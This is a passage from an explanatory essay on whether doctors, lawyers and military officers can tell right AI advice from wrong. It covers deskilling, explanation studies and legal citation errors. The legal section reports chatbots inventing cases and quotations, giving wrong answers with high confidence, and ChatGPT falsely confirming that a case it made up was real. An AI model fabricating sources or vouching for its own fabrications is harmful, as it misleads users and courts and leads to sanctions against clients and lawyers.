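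Specific information would help more, such as which vessels the aneurysm software tends to misread, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of giving doctors that information.

### Losing the skill to notice errors

People can lose skill at a task when a machine does part of it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as a clinician's loss of existing competence because automation has reduced her independent practice.

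The most discussed evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. The centres had introduced software that marks possible polyps during the examination. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured how often the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, that rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

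That result is worrying because these were experienced doctors and the period was short. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres. The study also can't show whether any loss would last.

A Norwegian trial found no comparable loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

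| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results before AI. For the inexperienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (a ratio of 1.03, after adjusting for differences between endoscopists), so they had done better with the software without clearly learning anything from it. But that comparison didn't adjust for differences between patients, and these doctors' patients tended to be older in the last phase, which makes polyps more likely. The doctors had also gained up to two years of ordinary experience by then. Either change could hide a loss of skill. Some of these doctors also did very few examinations in that phase.

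The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using the software. It's also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, which hadn't improved their results, and so lost little skill by using it. The Norwegian trial also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in detecting those. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, although the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a decline.

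A decline in unaided detection would matter even in a hospital where the software is always on, because an endoscopist can notice that it has missed a polyp only by finding the polyp herself. That skill seemed to decline in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues mention a possible mechanism from Troya and colleagues, who found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was running. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a mark may search less widely, and then she has no judgment of her own to compare with the software's when it marks nothing.

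The same thing can happen with advice she questions. If the bone X-ray doctor's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the 90%-accurate system is right in 79% of their disagreements instead of 69%. She should then defer to it more often, which may leave her with even less practice. The system's correct answers can keep her overall results good, so she may not notice how much skill she has lost until it makes a mistake she would once have caught.

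## Do explanations help professionals tell right advice from wrong?

A doctor who has lost some of her skill might still catch a system's mistakes if it showed her the reasons for each recommendation. The explanations would have to increase her acceptance of right advice more than her acceptance of wrong advice. Patients may be owed reasons even if explanations don't help doctors in this way.

The bone X-ray doctor in the earlier example is right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the system's. Suppose that when advice without an explanation contradicts her, she accepts it 60% of the time if it is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. The table compares two hypothetical kinds of explanation, each used with a system that is right 90% of the time and with one that is right 70% of the time.

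| | Right surprising advice accepted | Wrong surprising advice accepted | Final accuracy, 90% system | Final accuracy, 70% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 30% | 88.4% | 81.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | 80% | 50% | 90.4% | 79.2% |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 30% | 92.0% | 84.0% |

The persuasive explanation makes the doctor 20 percentage points more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, so she is no better at telling them apart. Her head of department could have had the same effect by telling her to trust the system more. Her accuracy still rises with the better system, because 18 of every 26 recommendations that contradict her are right. The same explanation lowers her accuracy with the weaker system, where only 14 of every 38 are right.

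Higher trust doesn't show whether an explanation helped professionals judge the advice or only persuaded them to follow it, and higher average accuracy doesn't necessarily show this either. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted a system more, and felt surer of their diagnoses, when it explained its classifications. Either kind of explanation could produce that result. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports better accuracy too. That is more encouraging, but persuasion alone could also improve accuracy if the system was usually right.

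*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people classified cases with the help of AI predictions, some of which came with written explanations of varying persuasiveness. However persuasive they were, the explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy compared with the prediction alone. The more persuasive ones may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but that result is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

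### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. On this account, explanations often disappoint because most describe how the system reached its answer rather than helping the person check it.

Fok and Weld give the example of a program that reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. Finding a route might take a long search, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it doesn't, the answer is right, however unreliable the program is in general. Without the line, a person would have to trust the program blindly or solve the maze herself. They think even a line covering 90% of the route would help, because it would leave little to work out.

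Even here, the check can only confirm that an answer is right. If the line crosses a wall, the answer isn't necessarily wrong, because there may be another route that the program missed.

A citation that a lawyer can open is fairly similar to the drawn path. In the closest example that Fok and Weld discuss, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source settles a factual question, such as where Einstein was born. A lawyer can read the cited decision to check whether the tool's description of it is accurate, but still has to find out whether a later court disagreed.

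A heat map over a scan colours the regions that influenced the system most. It shows a doctor where the output came from, but it doesn't tell her whether the grey patch there is a tumour. Fok and Weld describe two ways in which this kind of explanation lets people down:

- The system may look in a sensible place and still misread what is there. The map then reassures the doctor about a wrong answer.
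- The system may be right although the map highlights something irrelevant. A doctor who rejects the answer for that reason loses a correct diagnosis, and one who keeps an open mind still has to read the scan from scratch.

The map is useful when it reveals an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer detector relying on a mark outside the lung. It can also help if looking at the right spot is enough to settle the question. The arrows on chest X-rays in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues may have helped emergency doctors in this way, but they wouldn't help a patient who can't read an X-ray. Fok and Weld take a related condition from research on how groups solve problems. Members who can't find the solution themselves must know enough to recognise it when they are shown it.

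They support their argument by sorting 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. Their standard of success is demanding, because the person and the AI together must do better than either does alone.

| | Together they beat both | They beat both, but also did so without explanations | They did not beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation let people verify the answer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 0 | 3 | 21 |

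This pattern may be less clear than it looks. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, could see the published results when they did so, and say elsewhere that verification is a matter of degree. The five successes involved mazes, trivia, encyclopedia questions and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Sepsis treatment, pretrial detention and the prediction of reoffending are all in the bottom row of the table. The table is therefore good evidence that the usual explanations don't help much with professional decisions, but it contains no medical or legal example of an explanation that allowed verification.

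For some decisions, there may never be an explanation that can confirm the AI's advice. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, so no explanation given at the bail hearing can show that the prediction is right.

If Fok and Weld are right, it also matters less than one might think whether an explanation reflects how the system actually works, at least for a single decision. A mathematician may guess a result and prove it afterwards, and a colleague can check the proof even though it doesn't describe how she reached the result. Faithful explanations still help people who build and audit systems, as the readable rule helped the pneumonia team.

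Knowing which errors a system tends to make can also help a doctor, even without an explanation of the case in front of her. If she knows that it rarely raises a false alarm but often misses problems, she can accept its alarms readily and scrutinize the cases it marks as clear. Doctors seem to want this sort of knowledge. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites a study by Cai and colleagues in which pathologists asked how conservative or liberal an AI tool's decisions were and what data it had learned from.

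### Doctors and lay people looking at skin

In August 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study that tested several kinds of explanation on people with very different amounts of medical knowledge. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 people took part, from members of the public to primary care doctors. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes the four forms in which they saw an AI system's advice:

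- a prediction and a confidence level, with no explanation
- a prediction with images of similar cases
- a prediction with a heat map
- a prediction with reasons written by a large language model

The lay participants had to decide whether a mole was cancerous. The doctors had the harder task of naming the skin diseases an image might show.

Written reasons increased the AI's effect on lay people's accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4% with written reasons, more than with the bare prediction or the similar images. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with written reasons, compared with 14.6% for the bare prediction. If these figures are percentage points, an AI with written reasons would help lay people only if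 it was right in more than about 61% of cases. The AI in the study was right often enough that lay people did better overall. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that lay people improved because they relied on a very good model, and that the model did more harm when it was wrong than good when it was right.

Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, which suggests that they were not checking the explanations against the picture.

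By contrast, Zewe reports that wrong advice didn't mislead the doctors, though the Columbia account describes an effect that fades sharply with training without disappearing. The doctors' accuracy rose by 25.8% with the bare prediction and by 17.7% with written reasons. DHInsights notes that this difference was not statistically significant, so it isn't good evidence that the reasons held the doctors back, but adding them produced no detectable gain in accuracy either.

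Orson Xu, the lead author, thinks doctors and lay people used the same explanations for different purposes. A doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This fits the argument about verification, since only the doctor knows enough to check a sentence about an irregular border.

But the two groups also did different tasks, which makes the comparison much less reliable. Wrong advice can lower a doctor's score only on images she would have diagnosed correctly by herself. Naming a skin disease from a photograph is difficult, so there may have been few of these images, and that could explain some of the doctors' apparent resistance to wrong advice.

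Written reasons did make the doctors' confidence match their accuracy better, so they had a better idea of when they might be wrong. This makes no difference in an experiment, but in a clinic an unsure doctor can take a biopsy or send the patient to a dermatologist.

The people who deferred most to the AI had also done worst without it. As with the beginners in the aneurysm experiment, this doesn't by itself prove poor judgement. People also deferred more when they saw the explanation before forming their own view, which is harder to defend. The figures are broken down by whether the advice was right, but not by whether it surprised people or agreed with them.

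### Written reasons for turning down a proposal

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes the most direct comparison of AI recommendations with and without written reasons. In this field experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 proposals for improving fairness in global health, all from a competition for inventors. One group worked without AI, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

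In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports results from a later version of the paper. Recommendations without reasons improved decisions, as judged by an independent panel of experts. Recommendations with reasons didn't, even though people followed them more. People were particularly likely to follow advice to reject a proposal when it came with reasons, so they turned down more proposals that the panel would have let through.

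Lane's team thinks people stopped checking. They write, in a passage Wright quotes, that the reasons worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification."

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post by the consultancy Okoone, gives second-hand figures on how often evaluators agreed with GPT-4. Those working without AI matched what it would have recommended 54% of the time. Those who saw its recommendations agreed about 75% of the time, with or without written reasons. If everyone who would have agreed anyway still did so, the AI changed people's minds in nearly half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Because agreement was about the same in both AI groups, the reasons seem to have affected which recommendations people followed more than how many.

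It is unclear how far this applies to hospitals. Wright calls all 228 people experienced evaluators, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes the 156 community screeners, about two-thirds of the total, as non-experts. Okoone also reports that the standard of correctness was the opinion of four people. Nobody knows whether the rejected proposals would have worked, and for the same reason a screener couldn't have verified the AI's objections in an afternoon. Persuasive text can mislead readers more easily in a task like that than in one where they can check the advice against an X-ray.

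A radiology experiment, however, suggests that explanations can help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians written cases with a language model's suggested diagnosis, and compared several formats for the model's explanation. Physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning did 7.2% better than those who saw the standard output without an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

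The evidence is modest. If the steps made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, and the steps may have improved the average partly by persuading radiologists rather than by helping them check the advice. But the result is what one would expect if radiologists can compare each step with the case. For example, "The lesion has a smooth edge, so a benign cause is more likely" contains one claim about the image and one about medicine, and a radiologist can check both. A reader told that a health project won't attract enough users has no such evidence to examine.

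### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Unlike these experiments, one in chess tested whether an explanation can teach an expert something that no expert knew. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any human player. Some of its moves baffle grandmasters. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues tried to extract the ideas behind such moves and teach them to people.

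Their method had four stages:

1. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They looked for patterns of activity inside its neural network that were consistently stronger in the preferred lines, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.
2. They kept the concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, because the others were probably familiar already.
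3. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept. If it then did better on new positions of the same kind, they counted the concept as teachable.
4. Four top grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and afterwards tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four did better on the new puzzles, though some improved much more than others. They learned the concepts from examples, without any verbal explanation.

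The grandmaster experiment is rare evidence about advice that was surprising and, as far as anyone can tell, right. It shows that the best people in a field can learn something new to them from a machine. But only four players took part, and no comparison group spent the same time studying ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may reflect practice. The experiment also included no deliberately bad advice, so it can't show whether the grandmasters would have spotted a false concept among the true ones.

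Chess is unusually well suited to learning from a machine. Both players see the whole board, and the rules never change. A grandmaster who doubts a move can play out the replies, and AlphaZero's record of wins is strong evidence that its choices are good. A doctor, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and can't go back and treat the same patient differently. A battle plan is even harder to judge, because the enemy hides information and the commander can try the plan only once.

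The seed sorters at the plant-breeding company were in a position closer to the grandmasters' because they could check the machine's choices against the growing plants. A hospital department could try something similar by following up its disagreements with a system, but learning this way would take months, which is too slow to help a doctor with a patient she has to see this afternoon.

### Evidence for and against several options

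Another weakness of an argument for a single recommendation is that it may be valid without showing that the alternatives are worse. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a different maze, where the task is to find the closest of three exits. A program names one exit and draws a route to it. The route may be valid, but it doesn't show that the routes to the other two exits are longer. Fok and Weld predict that the drawing would help only if it included the shortest route to every exit.

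Many professional decisions require comparing options. Evidence that a drug works, for example, doesn't show that it is the best of the three available. Several researchers have therefore proposed systems that present the evidence for and against several options and leave the choice to the person. For a patient with chest pain, such a system might list the evidence for and against a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung and a torn muscle. Like Buijsman's proposed sepsis system, it would give the doctor possibilities to test instead of a diagnosis.

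Fregosi and colleagues designed two versions of this arrangement, which they call judicial protocols. In one, a single system presents two competing diagnoses with a justification for each. In the other, two systems each argue for a different diagnosis. Medical students and clinicians in Milan were to diagnose five cases with an ordinary single recommendation and then five with one of the judicial protocols. Fregosi and colleagues were still collecting data when they described the study in 2025. They acknowledged that any improvement might come from practice, because everyone uses the ordinary system first.

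In their version, the systems also give persuasive arguments for both diagnoses, although at most one can be right. If the arguments are equally convincing, the doctor may have to rely on her own judgement. She benefits if one of the diagnoses is right and she had overlooked it. If neither is right, two confident arguments could keep her from thinking of a third diagnosis.

The closest thing to a test of showing professionals balanced evidence had a discouraging result. One format in the radiology experiment gave physicians a differential diagnosis, a set of diseases that could explain the findings. Spitzer and colleagues report that physicians did 9.7% better with step-by-step reasoning than with this format, but only 7.2% better than with unexplained output. Physicians who saw several diagnoses therefore seem to have done no better than those who saw no explanation. A fuller version could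 still work, because a list of possible diseases doesn't give a balanced account of the evidence against each one. Lane's team also suggests testing reasons to accept a proposal alongside reasons to reject it.

Making people compare options has drawbacks. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that earlier attempts to make people think harder about AI advice reduced overreliance, but that people liked using them less and some took longer. A breast radiologist with less than three minutes per patient would hardly have time to compare three diagnoses for every speck of calcium.

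A contrastive explanation takes less reading. It compares the system's answer with the one the person was likely to give, and explains the difference. This suits counterintuitive advice, because the doctor usually wants to know why the system didn't reach her own conclusion. It is less useful if the system guesses her conclusion wrongly. A hospital could avoid the guesswork by asking her to record a diagnosis first, but the swallowing-disorder experiment suggests that in difficult cases this could also make her more reluctant to change it.

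## Can lawyers catch what an AI system gets wrong?

Lawyers can check AI advice more directly than most doctors can, because the law is written down. If a research tool cites a court decision, they can read it. But lawyers keep filing documents that cite nonexistent cases.

Those invented cases are seldom counterintuitive. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to support her argument usually gets a case that supports it, so the result doesn't surprise her. Almost all the evidence about lawyers concerns plausible errors, and very little concerns correct advice that seemed wrong.

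### Five errors, from easiest to hardest to detect

The times in this table are rough estimates for a lawyer who subscribes to a full legal database.

| Error | Check that catches it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Look up the citation | A minute or two |
| The quotation is false | Search the decision for the exact words | A few minutes |
| The case is real but doesn't support the claim | Read the relevant part of the decision, or all of it | Half an hour or more |
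| The rule is out of date | Look for later decisions and changes to the statute | Minutes if there are none, hours if there are many |
| The argument is weak but sounds certain | Research the question again, including the other side | Hours or days |

Even checking that a cited case exists is harder without a subscription to a legal database. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, looked up 27,949 citations from appeal briefs that lawyers filed before chatbots existed. CourtListener, a large free database, had no record of about one in ten, so a failed search there doesn't prove that a case is fake.

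False quotations can sound right to someone who knows the case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a real filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but quoted a sentence about lawyers' duty to supervise that isn't in the decision. The sentence resembles general principles from the *Zubulake* rulings, so a lawyer who remembered them might not think to search for it.

In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), public defenders, who represent people too poor to pay for a lawyer, described the third kind of error. One said that the AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis, the two big commercial databases, often cite cases for principles that the cases don't contain. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, a tool might reply that the courts are split and cite a decision allowing the defence under certain conditions. Anyone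 who opened that decision would find that it didn't support the answer. Another defender asked a tool about ordering a mistrial because of something that happened after the trial. The tool cited a decision about a man's later trial that mentioned an earlier mistrial only as background.

Both lawyers noticed the error because they read the decisions. The interviews can't show how often they or their colleagues missed one, and most of the 17 people interviewed hadn't used AI for work. Half an hour per case is also a lot to ask when some public defenders in Louisiana have as many as 1,000 clients.

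Reading the cited decision doesn't reveal the fourth kind of error. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) describes a 2022 ruling by India's Supreme Court that a change to contract law did not apply to earlier contracts. The court recalled that judgment in late 2024, which reopened the question. Meta AI treated the question as settled and rated its confidence at 10 out of 10. A lawyer who read only the 2022 judgment could easily have agreed.

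The last kind of error is an omission, which may involve no false statement. A draft can cite genuine decisions and quote them accurately but leave out the one decision that binds the court. Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that nothing in the draft reveals such an omission, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the work she gave to the tool.

### Can software check the citations?

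Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of 1,000 extracts from real briefs, added 300 AI-written summaries of decisions, and asked AI systems to find the errors. GPT-5, working with legal databases and web search, found 84% of them, including 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated rulings. It found only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. About six in ten of the passages it flagged contained no errors. Claude Code, running a newer model, raised far fewer false alarms but found only 63% of the errors.

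Verma tested a harder version of the page problem with fourteen AI configurations. They caught at least 93% of citations replaced with one from an unrelated document. In court opinions, they caught between 37% and 61% of the changes when Verma kept the right case and changed only the page. They often missed these changes because the new page discussed a similar topic. A wrong page can be a harmless slip, but here it represents the difficulty of telling a passage that supports the claim from one that is merely on the same subject.

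Suppose a brief has 100 citations and five of them point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured for court opinions, GPT-4o would catch three of the five but also flag 33 good citations, leaving the lawyer with 36 to read. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag only four good citations, but it would miss most of the errors, catching about two.

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave AI models a full decision and a claim about it. The best models judged up to 97% of the claims correctly. But they were better at noticing that a decision contradicted a claim than that it didn't address the claim at all, which was the problem with the mistrial case.

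These experiments tested software rather than lawyers. To check his expected answers, Verma asked three legal analysts to judge 23 citations from each of his two collections, and they agreed with those answers 88% and 84% of the time. But each analyst knew which citation to examine, whereas a lawyer reviewing a 60-page draft would have to work out which ones to check.

### Does the system know when it is wrong?

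A lawyer could save time by checking only the answers the system seems unsure about. John and colleagues tested whether this works by giving three consumer chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law. For each problem, the chatbots had to give a verdict and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
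| Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

Meta AI gave a confidence score of at least 9 for each of its 19 mistakes, so its scores would have been useless as a warning. In one problem, a buyer hired someone else to complete a deal without first notifying the seller. The amended law requires 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity invented a seven-day period for the seller to fix the problem.

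The prompt may have inflated the scores, because it told each chatbot to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. Each chatbot got only one more problem wrong in the ten about recently amended law than in the ten about damages and contract terms, which is thin evidence for John and colleagues' argument that the chatbots did especially badly on the amendments.

The second half of the study surveyed 380 Indian law students but didn't test whether they could spot a wrong answer. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated their own habit of checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never come across one. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences teach people to check. It could equally be that students who check more find more invented citations.

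### Asking the machine to confirm its own answer

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made invented citations famous, lawyers for a man suing an airline filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, complete with quotations. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. When the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged the cases, the man's lawyers filed sworn statements vouching for them. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), the sworn statements turned an oversight into deliberate misrepresentation. The judge sanctioned two of the man's lawyers.

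The lawyer couldn't verify the case by asking ChatGPT, because ChatGPT had invented it. Lawyers have since made the same mistake in more elaborate ways. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases the brief cited didn't exist. He then filed two more documents with false citations, one of them in reply to the court's demand for an explanation. In February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment, so the client lost because of the lawyer's filings.

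The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in time to correct them. They were in a first draft that the lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

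Using several AI tools does not eliminate errors either. *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026) reports a Connecticut case from August 2026 in which a lawyer drafted a filing with three AI tools, and the filing still contained four false quotations and four misstated rulings.

More reviewers may not help if each assumes that another has read the cases. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* recounts an Illinois case from December 2025 in which a partner at a firm of roughly 440 lawyers put ChatGPT's text into a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. They did, but the lead lawyer said he didn't consider checking the cases to be part of his final review. The court sanctioned the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

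### Why the number of cases isn't an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known database of such cases. Williams puts its total at more than 2,293. In the latest breakdown, the software vendor Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026. Of these, 587 involved a lawyer, and nearly all the others involved people representing themselves, who have no lawyer to check the AI's output. Cheong and colleagues report similar proportions in an earlier worldwide count, from April, with 509 lawyers, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges among 1,345 incidents.

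These are counts of court decisions. Charlotin states that the database doesn't track every fake citation, or every use of AI in court. An error enters it only if the filer misses it, somebody else notices and a judge writes about it. The number therefore says little about how good lawyers are at catching errors, as two invented scenarios show:

| | Lawyers catch half | Lawyers catch nine-tenths |
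|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafts containing an invented case | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Filings that still contain it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Filings that a court notices and writes about | 600 | 600 |

A rising count is just as ambiguous. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker on which 1,264 of 2,203 matters date from 2026, but lawyers may not have become more careless. Williams mentions a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which a detector flagged about 1% of those from 2023 as containing AI-written text, and 18% of those from 2026. With that much more AI text in court, the count could rise even if lawyers checked more carefully than before. Judges may also have started looking harder for errors.

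Researchers can measure how often a system invents citations, but lawyers also have to consider how long a draft takes to check. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% in early models to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known, so each draft took longer to check.

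The database probably also overstates the share of errors that are simple, because anyone can show that a case doesn't exist, while a misleading summary of a real case may go unchallenged throughout a lawsuit.

### A duty to check without a way to know whether checking works

American lawyers have no general duty to avoid AI, but they do have a duty to check what it produces. The main national guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in 2024. As Williams summarises it, a lawyer must:

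- have a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, if necessary with help from someone who knows more
- verify its output, with an amount of effort that depends on the tool and the task

A lawyer may verify an AI tool's output less if earlier testing gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Cheong and colleagues add that the opinion makes lawyers responsible for supervising how others use these tools.

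Some courts and state bars are turning such advice into rules. A New York court system policy that took effect in June 2026 includes a model rule that individual judges can apply. The rule requires anyone who signs a filing to carefully review any AI-assisted text and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas is considering a similar rule.

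Williams, who works for the New York courts, read the rules, reports and training materials that govern AI use there. He argues that lawyers don't have the information they need to meet these requirements. To decide how far to rely on a tool, a lawyer would need to know how often it fails at a given task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. The studies he examined measure only how often tools fail, and only for particular tools at particular times. The New York documents repeatedly call for error rates and independent tests, but then rely on checklists, training and human review. They also tell legal aid organisations to measure their own error rates. In a Mississippi case that Williams cites, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm had a written policy requiring independent verification.

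A lawyer who opens every cited case doesn't need to know how often her tool invents cases, and the Mississippi lawyer could have caught the invented ones without any statistics. A lawyer does need error rates when she is deciding which checks to skip, as Opinion 512 allows. She also needs them for omissions, because the tool would be no help if she had to redo all the research every time to find what it missed.

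Lawyers do have good estimates of the error rate for one kind of software, which finds relevant documents in a large collection. They have people read a sample of the documents and use the results to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. Courts have accepted this method for over a decade. Williams doubts that it would work for a legal argument, which is a single piece of writing and not a sample from a larger set.

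### What opponents and judges catch

A court filing, unlike a diagnosis, goes to someone with a strong motive to find fault with it. In the Illinois case, opposing lawyers reported that one cited case seemed to have been invented. The lead lawyer replied that it was one citation out of 58. The opposing lawyers then identified fourteen places where the cited cases didn't support the brief's claims, and found more inventions in two earlier filings.

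An opposing lawyer may also find a binding case that the AI draft left out, because she is already looking for decisions that help her own client. This works only if the other side has a lawyer with time to look.

The same errors are hard for the filing lawyer, the opponent and the judge to catch. All three are likely to notice a case that doesn't exist, but they may all accept a plausible misreading of a long decision. Their combined checks therefore catch fewer errors than independent checks would. If each caught 80% of errors independently, fewer than one error in 100 would survive all three.

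Checking for errors also burdens people who didn't make them. Liu and colleagues list several rulings in which courts describe opponents and judges as badly placed to check. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court sanctioned a lawyer over fabricated quotations but refused to award his opponents any money, because they hadn't noticed the problem until the court raised it. The ruling gives lawyers a reason to check each other's citations, though it doesn't oblige them to. In the New York trademark case, by contrast, the court awarded $38,877.59 in October 2026 to the lawyer who reported the false citations.

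### What to do with an unfamiliar argument that may be right

The lawyer in the lease example has the opposite problem. His tool interprets the clause in a way that is new to him and would let his client leave early. He might be about to pass on the tool's mistake, or he might have misread the clause for years.

If the two cited decisions exist and support the point, he should check whether they are still good law and then look for contrary decisions. This search matters most when the argument is unfamiliar, because a well-known contrary decision would explain why he had never heard it. If he finds none, a property specialist may know whether other lawyers have tried the argument.

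A fake citation should make a lawyer distrust the tool, but it doesn't refute the argument. A lawyer who drops a point as soon as one citation fails may be giving up a sound argument. Charlotin told AFP, in the report The Straits Times carried, that some lawyers still win after filing hallucinations "because they were right on the merits". The Louisiana judge granted part of the motion that contained the seven bad quotations.

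No experiment seems to have tested how well lawyers can tell when an AI system is wrong. In the closest study Williams describes, Salinas and colleagues had law professors compare AI answers about contract law with answers from other professors. The professors generally preferred the AI's answers, but the study didn't measure whether the answers were correct or whether any surprised the professors. A proper test would record each lawyer's own view first, then show her unfamiliar arguments, some sound and some unsound, and count how many of each she accepted.

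Until someone runs that test, the lawyer can at least consider how much harm a mistake would do. He can take more risk in a negotiation or a brief than in advice that his client will act on straight away. If he puts the argument to a court and is open about how new it is, the landlord's lawyer and the judge will examine it before anyone relies on it. But if he tells his client to move out, nobody will examine the argument until the landlord sues, and by then she may owe rent on two homes.

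## How do military officers judge AI advice on targets and plans?

A recommended target is harder for an officer to check than a citation is for a lawyer. The lawyer can read the cited decision, and opposing counsel may read it even if she doesn't. The officer faces an enemy who hides equipment, sets out decoys and has no reason to correct her mistakes, and she may never learn whether she was right.

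Three recent studies suggest that military personnel are warier of AI advice than many doctors are. But officials who described the first day of the 2026 war with Iran said some staff relied too much on software.

### What a targeting system shows an officer

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), it combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture, which commanders use to choose targets and coordinate operations. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi lists drone footage, radar, satellite images and text among the inputs, and describes algorithms that pick out people and vehicles in the images.

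A target may appear on the screen because an algorithm has just detected it, or because someone classified a building as military years ago. In the second case, the software helps staff judge how well the building fits the aims of the operation. The officer needs to know how the target got there, because new detections and old classifications are prone to different errors.

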